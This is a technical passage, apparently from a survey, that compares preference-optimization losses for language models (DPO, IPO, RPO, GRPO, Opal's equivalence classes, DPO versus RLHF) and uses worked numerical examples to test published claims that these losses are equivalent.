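If the squared loss works best with beta at 1, the expansion implies that DPO should work best at about 2. Tang and colleagues found about 10 and described the result as what theory predicts. DPO's best beta was higher, as the expansion implies, but about five times the predicted value. A coarse search might explain part of this discrepancy. If the researchers tried betas a factor of ten apart, a true optimum of 2 could have shown up as 1 or 10. Margins may also have grown well past the range where the expansion is accurate.

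The exponential loss is harder to explain because it has the same ratio as the squared loss, 1, and so should have the same best beta, but it peaked near 10. Behavior at large margins may matter more than curvature at zero, since the exponential loss, like the logistic loss, keeps widening the margin indefinitely. The hinge loss is evidence against this explanation, because it also peaked near 10 even though it stops at $u=1$, as the truncated squared loss does. The only two losses with a low best beta were those that have a ratio of 1 and don't push $u$ beyond 1. With only six losses, that pattern could easily be a coincidence.

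The tenfold gap also disappeared when the data changed. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge 2,000 summaries. All six losses then did best with beta between 0.1 and 1, again with similar peak win rates. Even in the first experiment, Tang and colleagues put DPO's best beta at about 1 when they considered performance over all of training rather than near its peak. The expansion is therefore not a reliable way to calculate a new beta after changing the loss.

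### A different penalty

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, kept DPO's logistic curve and changed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The KL divergence belongs to a class called f-divergences. Each one comes from a convex function, written $g$ here, of the ratio $v=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Repeating DPO's derivation with another divergence gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta g'(v_w)-\beta g'(v_l)\big)$$

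where $v_w$ and $v_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and the rejected response. For RLHF's usual penalty, $g'(v)=\log v+1$, and the formula reduces to DPO. For the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, $g'(v)=-1/v$.

The derivation works only for divergences where $g'$ is invertible and undefined at $v=0$. For these divergences, the slope falls to minus infinity at zero, so the best policy never gives a response zero probability, and the unknown constant in the reward is the same for all responses and cancels. With the chi-squared divergence, the slope at zero is only $-2$, so the best policy may give a poor response a probability of exactly zero. This adds a term that differs between responses and does not cancel. Total variation distance also fails the condition. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* lists a later method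 that uses chi-squared to reduce over-optimization. Adding some ordinary KL divergence to a chi-squared penalty satisfies the condition, because the logarithm makes the slope fall to minus infinity at zero.

GPO contains none of these losses except DPO, because the others depend on more than the margin. In the running example, summary A's ratio is $e^1$ and summary B's is $e^{-4}$, so the forward KL version's gap, $g'(v_w)-g'(v_l)$, is about 54. If both log probabilities fall by 4, DPO's margin stays at 5, but the forward KL gap rises to about 2,961. At the original values, DPO raises A's log probability exactly as strongly as it lowers B's, whereas the forward KL version lowers B's 148 times as strongly as it raises A's. No choice of beta makes these losses equivalent. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the choice of divergence changed how varied the model's responses were.

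### A target for the gap

Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), a framework from NVIDIA, connects preference losses to reinforcement learning. DPO's derivation treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as an implicit reward, so the implicit reward gap between two responses is $\beta m$. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, write the loss as a distance between this gap and a target gap from a separate reward model $r^\star$:

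$$\mathbb{D}\big[\beta m\ \big\|\ \eta\, r^\star(x,y_1)-\eta\, r^\star(x,y_2)\big]$$

The setting $\eta$ scales the target. The implicit reward stays fixed, but the distance, the target, the number of responses and their source can vary.

One distance converts both gaps into probabilities with $\sigma$ and takes the KL divergence between the corresponding coin flips. If the target gap is infinite, the target probability is 1 and the distance reduces to $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which is the DPO loss. Using the same finite target for every pair gives cDPO, a variant that allows for some wrong labels. Squared distance with a target of $\frac12$ gives IPO, because IPO's target margin is $m=1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta m=\frac12$.

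All three methods use the same target for every pair. In NVIDIA's original version of RPO, which the company used to train Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, the target instead depended on how much better the preferred response was. The loss therefore included information that a plain preference label lacks.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) can have a gradient proportional to that of RPO with squared distance, although it looks quite unlike a preference loss. In RLOO, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training compares each response's score, after a KL penalty, with the average of the others. Suppose the model writes two responses with rewards of 3 and 1 and implicit rewards of 0.2 and $-0.1$. RLOO subtracts the implicit rewards as its KL penalty, which leaves 2.8 and 1.1, so it raises the first response's probability and lowers the second's, each with a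 weight of 1.7. RPO with squared distance compares the implicit reward gap of 0.3 with the target gap of 2. The shortfall is also 1.7, and the gradient moves both probabilities in the same directions with the same weights, up to a constant factor.

Sun and colleagues show that this works for any number of responses if $\eta$ is 1. The gradients match, which is a stronger result than a shared optimum, but the match requires fresh samples from the current policy, which training must treat as fixed. With two responses, IPO and RLOO then minimize the same squared distance, but IPO uses a constant target on stored pairs, while RLOO uses a reward model's target on new ones.

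SimPO fits RPO's formula much less well. Sun and colleagues include it only with its target lead $\gamma$ set to zero and a reference model whose log probability is proportional to response length. They note that this reference is not a valid probability distribution. Even then the match is inexact, because SimPO divides by length, while this reference subtracts a multiple of it. If the log probability of a 50-token response rises by 1, SimPO's score rises by 0.02 and RPO's by 1, before scaling by beta. No fixed reference can remove that difference. RPO also leaves out PPO, which assigns credit to individual tokens rather than whole responses.

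The framework led to a new method. RLOO combines fresh samples with squared distance, and nobody had paired fresh samples with the coin-flip distance in this way. Sun and colleagues extended the coin-flip distance to several responses, called the new method online RPO-bwd, and found that it outperformed RLOO in their tests.

### A list of parts

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) describes ten existing methods as combinations of seven components, without looking for a common derivation. Six of the components are the replaceable parts of DPO listed earlier, such as the link function and the reference model, and the seventh is a way of sampling the data. Such a list helps readers find overlaps hidden by different notation, but two methods with the same entries are not necessarily equivalent, and the list doesn't show what a loss converges to.

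When two responses have similar per-token probabilities, ORPO's preference term behaves like DPO with length normalization, no reference model and a beta of about 1.5 that changes from pair to pair. The term compares odds, but for such responses the difference in log-odds is close to the difference in log probability per token, divided by one minus the rejected response's per-token probability. In the running example, the exact difference in log-odds is 0.456 and the approximation is 0.420. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers had not noticed this connection, even though SimPO later made length normalization a central idea.

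The list also led them to reinterpret SimPO's $\gamma$. When they added a target lead to ordinary DPO, performance fell steadily as the lead grew, so a target lead evidently doesn't help by itself. They proposed that $\gamma$ takes the place of the missing reference model, acting as an imaginary one that gives the preferred response the same per-token lead on every pair (0.25 with the example's settings). This alone only relabels $\gamma$, since no such model has to exist and the loss is unchanged. But it gave them the idea of blending the imaginary reference with the real one, which produces a new loss.

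The evidence for the blend is mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Adding the blend to length-normalized DPO raised the win rate from 44.3% to 47.5% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but only from 61.4% to 61.9% with Llama 3 70B as judge. Their full method reached 51.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, compared with 48.4% for SimPO and 43.7% for DPO after extra tuning. The full method also included a change to the learning-rate warm-up, which is separate from the loss and added about a point.

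Entries in the list also interacted. A different way of sampling the training pairs slightly improved plain DPO but made length-normalized DPO worse, so a researcher can't predict how a new combination will perform by adding up the gains from its parts.

### Families that contain almost anything

*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) fits eight methods into a single formula by replacing RLHF's reference model with a "prior", $\zeta$. If training also optimizes the prior, the penalty becomes the mutual information between prompts and responses, a measure of how strongly the response depends on the prompt. If the prior is fixed, DPO's derivation gives DPO's loss with $\zeta$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and each of the eight methods corresponds to a choice of $\zeta$.

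Three of the losses, DPO, DICE and R-DPO, are true special cases of the formula, each with a reference model as the prior. DPO uses the ordinary reference model. DICE repeats DPO in rounds, using the previous round's model as the reference. R-DPO adds a length penalty, which is equivalent to running DPO with a reference model that assigns lower probability to long responses. All three priors stay fixed while the policy trains. But they depend on the prompt, which the mutual-information argument doesn't allow, so that argument adds nothing to the ordinary derivation of DPO.

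The priors for the other five, including SimPO, contain the policy that is being trained. SimPO's prior even depends on whether a response won or lost its comparison. A prior that moves with the policy invalidates the formula for the best policy, on which the whole derivation rests. All that remains is a substitution, and it works for any score $s(y)$ at all:

$$\zeta=\pi\,e^{-s/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\zeta}=s$$

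For instance, choosing $\zeta=\pi^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives DPO with every preference reversed. If priors like these are allowed, the family contains every loss that applies the logistic curve to a difference of scores, including losses that would ruin a model.

Tutunov and colleagues also prove that optimizing the prior and the policy together achieves a loss at least as low as any fixed prior. Any extra free variable would have this effect, and a lower loss need not mean a better model. For example, a prior that makes the preferred responses very unlikely reduces the loss without changing the policy. The paper has no experiments that could show a benefit. Tutunov and colleagues could have included ORPO by adding constraints to the formula but, to their credit, were reluctant to do so without a principled reason.

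Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, make a broader claim with less support, that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are all special cases of ΨPO. The formula they call ΨPO is GPO's, which applies a curve to the margin, and their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. KTO doesn't fit that formula because its loss depends on more than the margin. SimPO and ORPO have no reference model from which to compute the margin, and GRPO doesn't use preference pairs.

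A framework can make predictions only if its components are fixed before anyone looks at the method it is supposed to explain. GPO's conversion between betas meets this standard, and Tang and colleagues' own data could contradict it. A prior derived backwards from SimPO's loss doesn't meet it, because the prior adds no information to the loss. One quick check is whether a framework admits an obviously bad loss, such as DPO with reversed preferences. GPO excludes this loss because its curve slopes upward at zero, but the mutual-information family admits it when using the priors it needs for SimPO.

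## Can a procedure prove that two objectives are equivalent?

A procedure can prove that two losses are equivalent once somebody has translated both into a form it can process, but errors can enter in the translation. Gaikwad's algorithm, Opal, reduces a preference loss to a standard form. Two losses with the same form count as equivalent. If a loss has no standard form, Opal returns a counterexample that a reader can check by hand. Gaikwad ran it on 33 methods and concluded that most of the differences among them are reparameterizations. Several of these verdicts don't hold for the losses that the original papers define.

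### Three operations and three conditions

Opal treats a loss as a gap between two scores that passes through three kinds of operation. "Add" gives each response its own bonus or penalty, "reweight" multiplies the gap, and "link" applies a curve to it.

DPO can use one of each. In the running example, the gap between the policy's log probabilities for summaries A and B is 3. Subtracting the reference model's log probabilities increases it to 5, which is DPO's margin. Reweighting by a beta of 0.1 gives 0.5, and the logistic link converts that to the loss of 0.474.

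A loss has a standard form if it meets three conditions:

- The gaps come from one score per response, so they add up across pairs.
- The weight can depend on the prompt but not on the pair.
- The link is strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls.

When all three hold, Opal merges the operations until one of each kind is left. It then shifts the scores to average zero, which leaves every gap unchanged. If A and B were the only possible responses, their scaled scores of 0.1 and $-0.4$ would become 0.25 and $-0.25$. A hash function then condenses the result into a short string, or fingerprint, so two losses can be compared by their fingerprints.

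This argument has two gaps. The first is that centering fixes the level of the scores but not their scale. Doubling every score and halving the weight leaves the loss unchanged, so the same loss can be written in several forms and the form is not unique. Adding a rule that fixes the scale would close this gap.

The other gap is harder to repair. Gaikwad defines two methods as equivalent if they rank responses in the same order, then wrongly claims that this amounts to having equal centered scores. Scores of 2, 0 and $-2$ give the same order as 5, 0 and $-5$. The fingerprint is stricter than equal scores because it also covers the weight and the link. Opal therefore has three standards of equivalence, and only the fingerprint distinguishes DPO from DPO with every preference reversed. The other two standards treat them as equivalent, because both use the same scores and a strictly monotone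 link.

### The verdicts

| Verdict | Methods |
|---|---|
| Same form as DPO (10 methods) | DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO, rDPO |
| Share a form with one other method (4) | SimPO with ORPO, IPO with IPO-MD |
| Have a form of their own (11) | f-DPO, alpha-DPO, CPO, R-DPO, TDPO, SLiC-HF, RRHF and four older ranking losses |
| No standard form (5) | GRPO, RLOO, KTO, WPO, BCO |
| Outside Opal's scope (3) | PPO, ReMax, RTO |

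The first three rows list 25 reducible methods with 14 distinct forms. Gaikwad describes the other eight methods as "provably irreducible", but the proofs cover at most five. PPO and ReMax score each response separately and RTO works token by token, so none of the three has a gap between two whole responses for Opal to process. Gaikwad concedes this in the body of the paper.

### Do they match the published losses?

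IPO doesn't meet Opal's condition that the link be strictly monotone, because its squared link rises again beyond the target margin. Gaikwad's table nevertheless marks IPO as meeting all three conditions. SLiC-HF's hinge also fails this condition because it goes flat. Gaikwad needs the condition to argue that equivalent losses push the policy in the same direction. That argument fails for IPO and DPO, which push in opposite directions once a margin passes IPO's target.

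cDPO has the same problem, and Opal places it in DPO's own class. If $\varepsilon$ is the assumed fraction of wrong labels, cDPO's loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, this loss stops falling when the scaled margin $\beta m$ reaches 2.2 and then rises, unlike DPO's.

Nash-MD is further from DPO. It treats alignment as a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred response, and it seeks the policy that no rival can beat. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) gives the solution of this game with a KL penalty. In that solution, the exponent that reweights each response is its win rate against the trained policy itself, divided by beta. With only two possible responses, the best scaled margin is $p-\frac12$, where $p$ is the fraction of annotators who prefer A. The table compares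 this with the best margins for DPO and cDPO.

| Annotators who prefer A | DPO | cDPO ($\varepsilon=0.1$) | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no finite optimum | 2.20 | 0.50 |

Changing beta cannot turn one column into another. With beta at 1 and 99% agreement, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by 99, cDPO by about 8, and Nash-MD by 1.6. For two responses, Nash-MD has the same optimum as the version of IPO that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote, so if Nash-MD belongs with any method in Opal's table, it is IPO.

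SPPO is Gaikwad's worked example of an equivalence, and it is probably the clearest error. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced the method, which trains in rounds. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of a round and $P$ the estimated probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$. The loss for one pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_w)}-\eta\left(P-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2+\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_t(y_l)}+\eta\left(P-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

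SPPO's published loss has no logistic curve and gives each response its own target, so it is pointwise, and no simplification can turn it into a function of the margin. Gaikwad nevertheless writes that SPPO has DPO's margin "after simplification" and assigns it DPO's loss.

If $\pi_t$ is the reference model, $\eta$ is 10 and $P$ is 1 in the running example, SPPO's targets are 5 for A's log ratio and $-5$ for B's. These match the targets in Cal-DPO's squared terms, so SPPO's loss also rises from 17 to 73 if both log probabilities fall by 4. That fall puts B's log ratio at $-8$, below its target, so SPPO then raises the probability of the rejected summary, while DPO keeps lowering it.

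RSO and XPO differ from DPO partly in where their responses come from. RSO uses a reward model to filter samples until they resemble the output of the optimal policy. XPO samples during training and adds a term to the loss that encourages exploration. Opal has no operation for sampling, so it can't represent where either method's responses come from. Sampling can change DPO's optimum unless preferences always fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and they often don't. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) characterizes DPO's optimum for general preferences by a condition that includes the sampling distribution.

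The effect can be large enough to change the ranking. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51%, and B to C 99%. If each pair appears equally often in the dataset, DPO ranks B first, because B wins 74% of its comparisons and A wins 51%. If C almost never appears, as might happen when a good policy generates the responses, DPO ranks A first. Nash-MD also favors A when beta is small. With beta at 0.01 and a reference model that generates all three equally often, its optimal policy generates A about 2.7 times as often as B.

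So the ten methods in DPO's class don't share a formula, a gradient or, in general, an optimum. Most of them still give the same ranking, provided that preferences fit a single set of scores and both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one source. This is roughly how Gaikwad defines equivalence. It is too weak to support the paper's practical advice to choose among equivalent methods for convenience and numerical stability and not to expect different final performance.

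SimPO and ORPO are a milder case. They rank responses in the same order but with different gaps between scores, and only ORPO has a fine-tuning term.

The algebra is still useful. If a new loss only adds a fixed bonus to each response, Opal's merging rule correctly proves that it is DPO with a different reference model. But someone has to write each method as a list of operations before the algorithm starts, and the fingerprints match because those lists match. Most of the errors above seem to come from writing the lists.

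### The GRPO counterexample

Researchers call the standardized reward that GRPO gives each response its advantage. Gaikwad's counterexample uses four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and $-0.2$. In a group made up of only the first two, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are 1 and $-1$ and the gap between them is 2.0. In the group of four, the mean is 0.425, the standard deviation is 0.438, and the advantages of the same two responses are 1.31 and 0.40. The gap is now 0.91. (Gaikwad prints 0.89, having rounded the standard deviation to 0.45.)

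These two groups differ in both size and membership, but changing the membership alone is enough to change the gap. If the last two rewards in the group of four were both 0.8, the gap in that group would be 2.83.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't quite show what Gaikwad says it does. An advantage sets how strongly an update raises or lowers a response's probability. DPO's counterpart is the weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows and so also varies between pairs at the same prompt. If the second condition applied to the strength of updates, DPO would fail it too. The real difference is narrower, in that DPO's weight depends only on the two responses, the policy and the reference model, whereas GRPO's also depends on the other responses in the group.

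Gaikwad also calls RLOO "group-dependent", but the counterexample doesn't apply to RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that this equals subtracting the group mean, up to a factor of $G/(G-1)$ for a group of size $G$. In any group of four, RLOO's gap between the first two responses is therefore 0.53, whatever the other two rewards are.

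### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO is secretly DPO. Gaikwad cites it for the opposite view, as an independent finding that GRPO's normalization produces distinct behavior. But the paper treats the normalization as a design choice that does not change the underlying objective.

They define a loss as "contrastive" if its gradient raises the token probabilities of good responses and lowers those of bad ones, each with some coefficient. They show that DPO and GRPO both fit this definition and conclude that the two optimize "the same underlying objective". But the definition doesn't limit the coefficients, not even their sign, so DPO with reversed preferences also fits.

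Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove a more specific relationship between GRPO and DPO. They assume that every reward is 0 or 1, that the group contains both, and that training doesn't use clipping, PPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy. GRPO's update is then a positively weighted sum of directions, one for each pair of a correct and an incorrect response. Each direction makes the correct response more likely and the incorrect one less likely. DPO's update is also a positively weighted sum of directions of this kind.

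The result extends to graded rewards. Let $s_i$ be the direction that raises the log probability of response $i$, $r_i$ its reward, $A_i$ its advantage and $\sigma_G$ the group's standard deviation. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's update is

$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i s_i=\frac{1}{G^2\sigma_G}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)$$

The sum on the right of this formula runs over pairs, and each pair pushes toward the response with the higher reward, as Truong and colleagues say. The weight contains $\sigma_G$, which depends on the whole group, as Gaikwad says. The theorem is about the directions and the counterexample is about the weights, so they don't conflict.

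Neither supports the claim that GRPO and DPO are the same objective, because changing the weights in an update can change its direction even if they all stay positive. Suppose two pairs of responses to one prompt affect a single parameter, one pushing it up with a strength of 1 and the other pushing it down with a strength of 0.8. With binary rewards, GRPO weights the pairs equally, so the parameter rises. Now suppose the policy has a DPO margin of 22 on the first pair and 0 on the second. With beta at 0.1, DPO's weights are 0.01 and 0.05, so the parameter falls. Truong and colleagues say that DPO preserves GRPO's "optimization direction", but their proof shows only that both updates are positive combinations of the same terms, which is also true of the updates from the hinge and exponential losses.

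The weights across prompts matter too. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, derive the same pairwise form with clipping included and show that GRPO scales each prompt's contribution by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.5 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 0.3 for one that it solves 10% of the time. When they removed the factor and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions it always got right rose faster and the share it always got wrong fell lower. (In *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026), by contrast, the pairwise form is a starting point for letting correct and incorrect answers inform each other during training.)

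The optima differ as well. When one answer always wins, DPO has no finite optimum, but GRPO does. Vojnovic and Yun worked out where GRPO settles, which depends on the group size. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers 10% of the time and beta is 0.04, which they cite as the default in a widely used training library. GRPO then settles on giving the better answer 96.4% of the time with groups of two, and 99.9% with very large groups. Neither figure depends on how much better the answer is, whereas RLHF's optimum with the same beta gives the better answer 58% of the time if the rewards differ by 0.1 and practically 100% if they differ by 1.

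This departure from RLHF comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation and from its KL penalty, whose gradient matches that of the forward KL divergence instead of the usual one. Vojnovic and Yun show that changing both brings the optimum back to RLHF's form.

GRPO comes closest to DPO in groups of two. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is then half the gap between the two rewards, so the gap cancels and every pair with unequal rewards gets the same weight. The update is the one DPO would make on freshly sampled pairs if its loss were linear instead of logistic. The two updates agree up to a constant factor when the margin is zero, but only DPO reduces a pair's weight as the policy learns it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another group method that takes on DPO's sigmoid form with two responses, and lists the ways it still differs from DPO, including fresh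 data, a moving reference point and soft targets instead of hard labels.

### What the experiments with groups of two tested

Wu and colleagues compared GRPO using groups of 2 responses per prompt with GRPO using groups of 16. They reasoned that if GRPO works by contrasting good and bad responses, two per prompt should be enough, even though two is far too few to estimate a mean and a standard deviation. They trained three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The runs with groups of 2 used eight times as many prompts per batch, to keep 512 responses in every batch, and a learning rate eight times as high. Each run made ten passes through its prompts.

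Groups of two needed an eighth of the generated responses and 21% of the training time that groups of 16 needed. Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, but that figure includes what the models could already do before training. Across the five training setups and five benchmarks, average accuracy was 22.4% before training, 38.3% after training with groups of two, and 39.4% with groups of 16, so groups of two kept about 94% of the improvement. The larger groups scored higher in 19 of the 25 comparisons, including all 15 with the smaller models.

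That is still a worthwhile trade-off for anyone paying for the computing. When Wu and colleagues replaced the pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, groups of two did better than groups of 16 in a longer run and took less time.

But the paper's results don't support its claim that group size affects only the noise in the updates. Its own analysis implies that group size also changes how much each prompt counts, with small groups giving less weight to hard problems. On average, groups of two weight a prompt by $p(1-p)$, while large groups weight it by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With groups of two, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time therefore counts 36% as much as one it solves half the time, compared with 60% for large groups.

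Small groups also waste more of their responses, because a group whose answers all earn the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. At a 10% success rate, this happens to 82% of groups of two and 19% of groups of 16. Wu and colleagues reply that, with the same total number of responses, many small groups are as likely to find a correct answer as a few large ones. In their main experiments, however, the small groups had an eighth as many responses in total as the large ones.

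Other researchers have found that larger groups do help. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reports that GRPO improves with group size, mainly because fewer groups are uninformative. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the model learned grade-school mathematics problems faster with larger groups, although each update still moved it along only about two directions. The useful group size seems to depend on the prompt's difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates that a faithful update takes about 10 responses for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 70 for one it solves 5% of the time.

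Wu and colleagues never trained a model with DPO, so their results can't show whether DPO would match GRPO. Truong and colleagues trained one, and it scored below a GRPO variant on all four benchmarks they used for the comparison.

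## Can losses with the same optimum still train different models?

They can, and DPO and RLHF are the best-studied case. The proofs of equal optima by Rafailov, Tang and their colleagues assume unlimited data covering every response, a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, and training that continues until the loss stops falling. No real run meets these conditions. A dataset often has only two responses per prompt, a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and developers may stop after a single pass through the data.

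### Does the equivalence hold even in theory?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence can fail even under ideal conditions. In their view, DPO's derivation has a hidden assumption, that RLHF's optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Their theorem states that the two methods optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every pair satisfies

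$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\ >\ -\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

So the reference model may favor the wrong response, but only by as much as the reward gap, divided by beta, can overcome.

The running example with two summaries can violate this condition. The reference model's log probabilities are $-42$ for A and $-40$ for B, so the left side is $-2$. If 52% of annotators prefer A, the reward gap is 0.08, and with beta at 0.1 the right side is $-0.8$. RLHF's optimal policy raises the log ratio of A to B from $-2$ to $-1.2$, so it is still about 3.3 times as likely to produce B as A.

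But DPO has the same optimum. Its optimal margin is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.52}{0.48}$, or 0.8, which also raises the log ratio from $-2$ to $-1.2$. The "only if" half of the theorem is therefore wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula only requires the optimal policy to favor A more than the reference model does, and the derivation works whichever summary ends up more likely. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF also favors the rejected response in these cases.

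They are right that, in practice, DPO's loss can fall while the policy still ranks a pair wrongly, and training may stop there. This can happen whenever the reference model starts with the wrong order, whether or not the pair meets their condition. They also warn that weakening gradients could trap the policy before it corrects the order. In the example, the gradient's weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 (times beta) by the time A and B are equally likely. If the reference model had favored B by 50 instead of 2, the weight would fall to 0.007, and the policy could get stuck.

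Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO, a name it shares with an older method), does change the optimum, by adding a target lead for the preferred response. The formula makes the lead proportional to the sum of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the two responses, which is about $2\times10^{18}$ in the running example and far larger for longer texts. No single setting could scale that sensibly for both short and long responses, so the code presumably uses something other than whole-response probabilities. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, against 25.1% for DPO, a difference within the noise. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, CPO scored 32.6% against DPO's 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals did not overlap.

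### A model that can't fit every preference

DPO and RLHF can train different models when the policy isn't flexible enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses worth 3, 2 and 1 points. The reference model writes each a third of the time. The policy has only one adjustable number, $\theta$, which multiplies the middle response's weight by $e^\theta$ and the best response's by $e^{-\theta}$, so it can't favor both over the worst response.

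Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the dataset pair the middle response with the worst. DPO can fit these only by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely. RLHF's reward model scores each response separately, so with unlimited data it learns all three values. The second stage then picks the $\theta$ that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. With beta at 1, the two optima are as follows:

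| Response | Reward | Reference | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| Middle | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| Worst | 1 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO has made the model worse than it was before training, even with unlimited, correctly labeled data and perfect optimization. The outcome depends on the mix of pairs the developers collected. If the three comparisons are equally common, DPO moves $\theta$ the right way. It moves $\theta$ the wrong way once middle-against-worst comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data, with the rest split evenly between the other two. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO finds the closest fit to the true rewards among those its policy can express, weighting each comparison by how often it appears.

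A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, so the example doesn't show how often real models have this problem. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training response an extra learned score to absorb preferences that the policy can't fit. A penalty restricts those scores to changes that would leave RLHF's solution roughly unchanged. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain is surprisingly large for exam questions, given that the training used general preference data, and it doesn't by itself establish that poor fit limited DPO's accuracy.

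The reward model can be the weak part instead. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works through the combinations, still assuming unlimited data, and measures performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
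| Policy can't | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

The "either can win" cell has an exception. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy does implicitly, DPO and RLHF perform equally well, even though neither can fit the preferences. So the equivalence can hold without fully flexible models if the two models have the same limits, but in practice they rarely do. In one well-known RLHF system, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion.

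Shi and colleagues checked the predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF performed better with the weak policy and DPO performed better with the weak reward model. The DPO runs used fresh samples from the current model, which in theory can't make DPO match RLHF when only the policy is too weak.

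### A harder target when data are scarce

A reward model and a policy of equal capacity may still need different amounts of data, because a simple rule for judging responses can turn into a complicated rule for writing them. The reward model only has to score a finished response, while the policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. The ideal probability of that token therefore depends on every continuation the reference model might write and on how good each one is.

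Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens. Suppose the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, a reward model fitted to use this sparsity has an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as much data, ignoring constants. The advantage comes partly from the fitting method, since developers don't normally specify how many features matter when they fit a reward model. But in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models also learned the preferences better than DPO when data were scarce.

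### How a preferred response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for the problem in the earlier example of the two summaries, where the preferred response becomes less likely even though the loss falls. The displacement is harmless if the responses that gain probability are just as good, but those responses can also mean the opposite of what annotators preferred.

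A language model chooses its next token by taking the dot product of an internal vector, computed from the text so far, with a stored vector for each token. A larger dot product makes a token more likely. If training can change only the internal vector, DPO moves it in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose annotators prefer "No", with vector $(2,1)$, to "Never", with vector $(3,0)$, and the first coordinate represents negation. The update direction is then $(2,1)-(3,0)=(-1,1)$, which lowers the negation coordinate.

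| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | $(2,1)$ | $-1$ | 85% | 24% |
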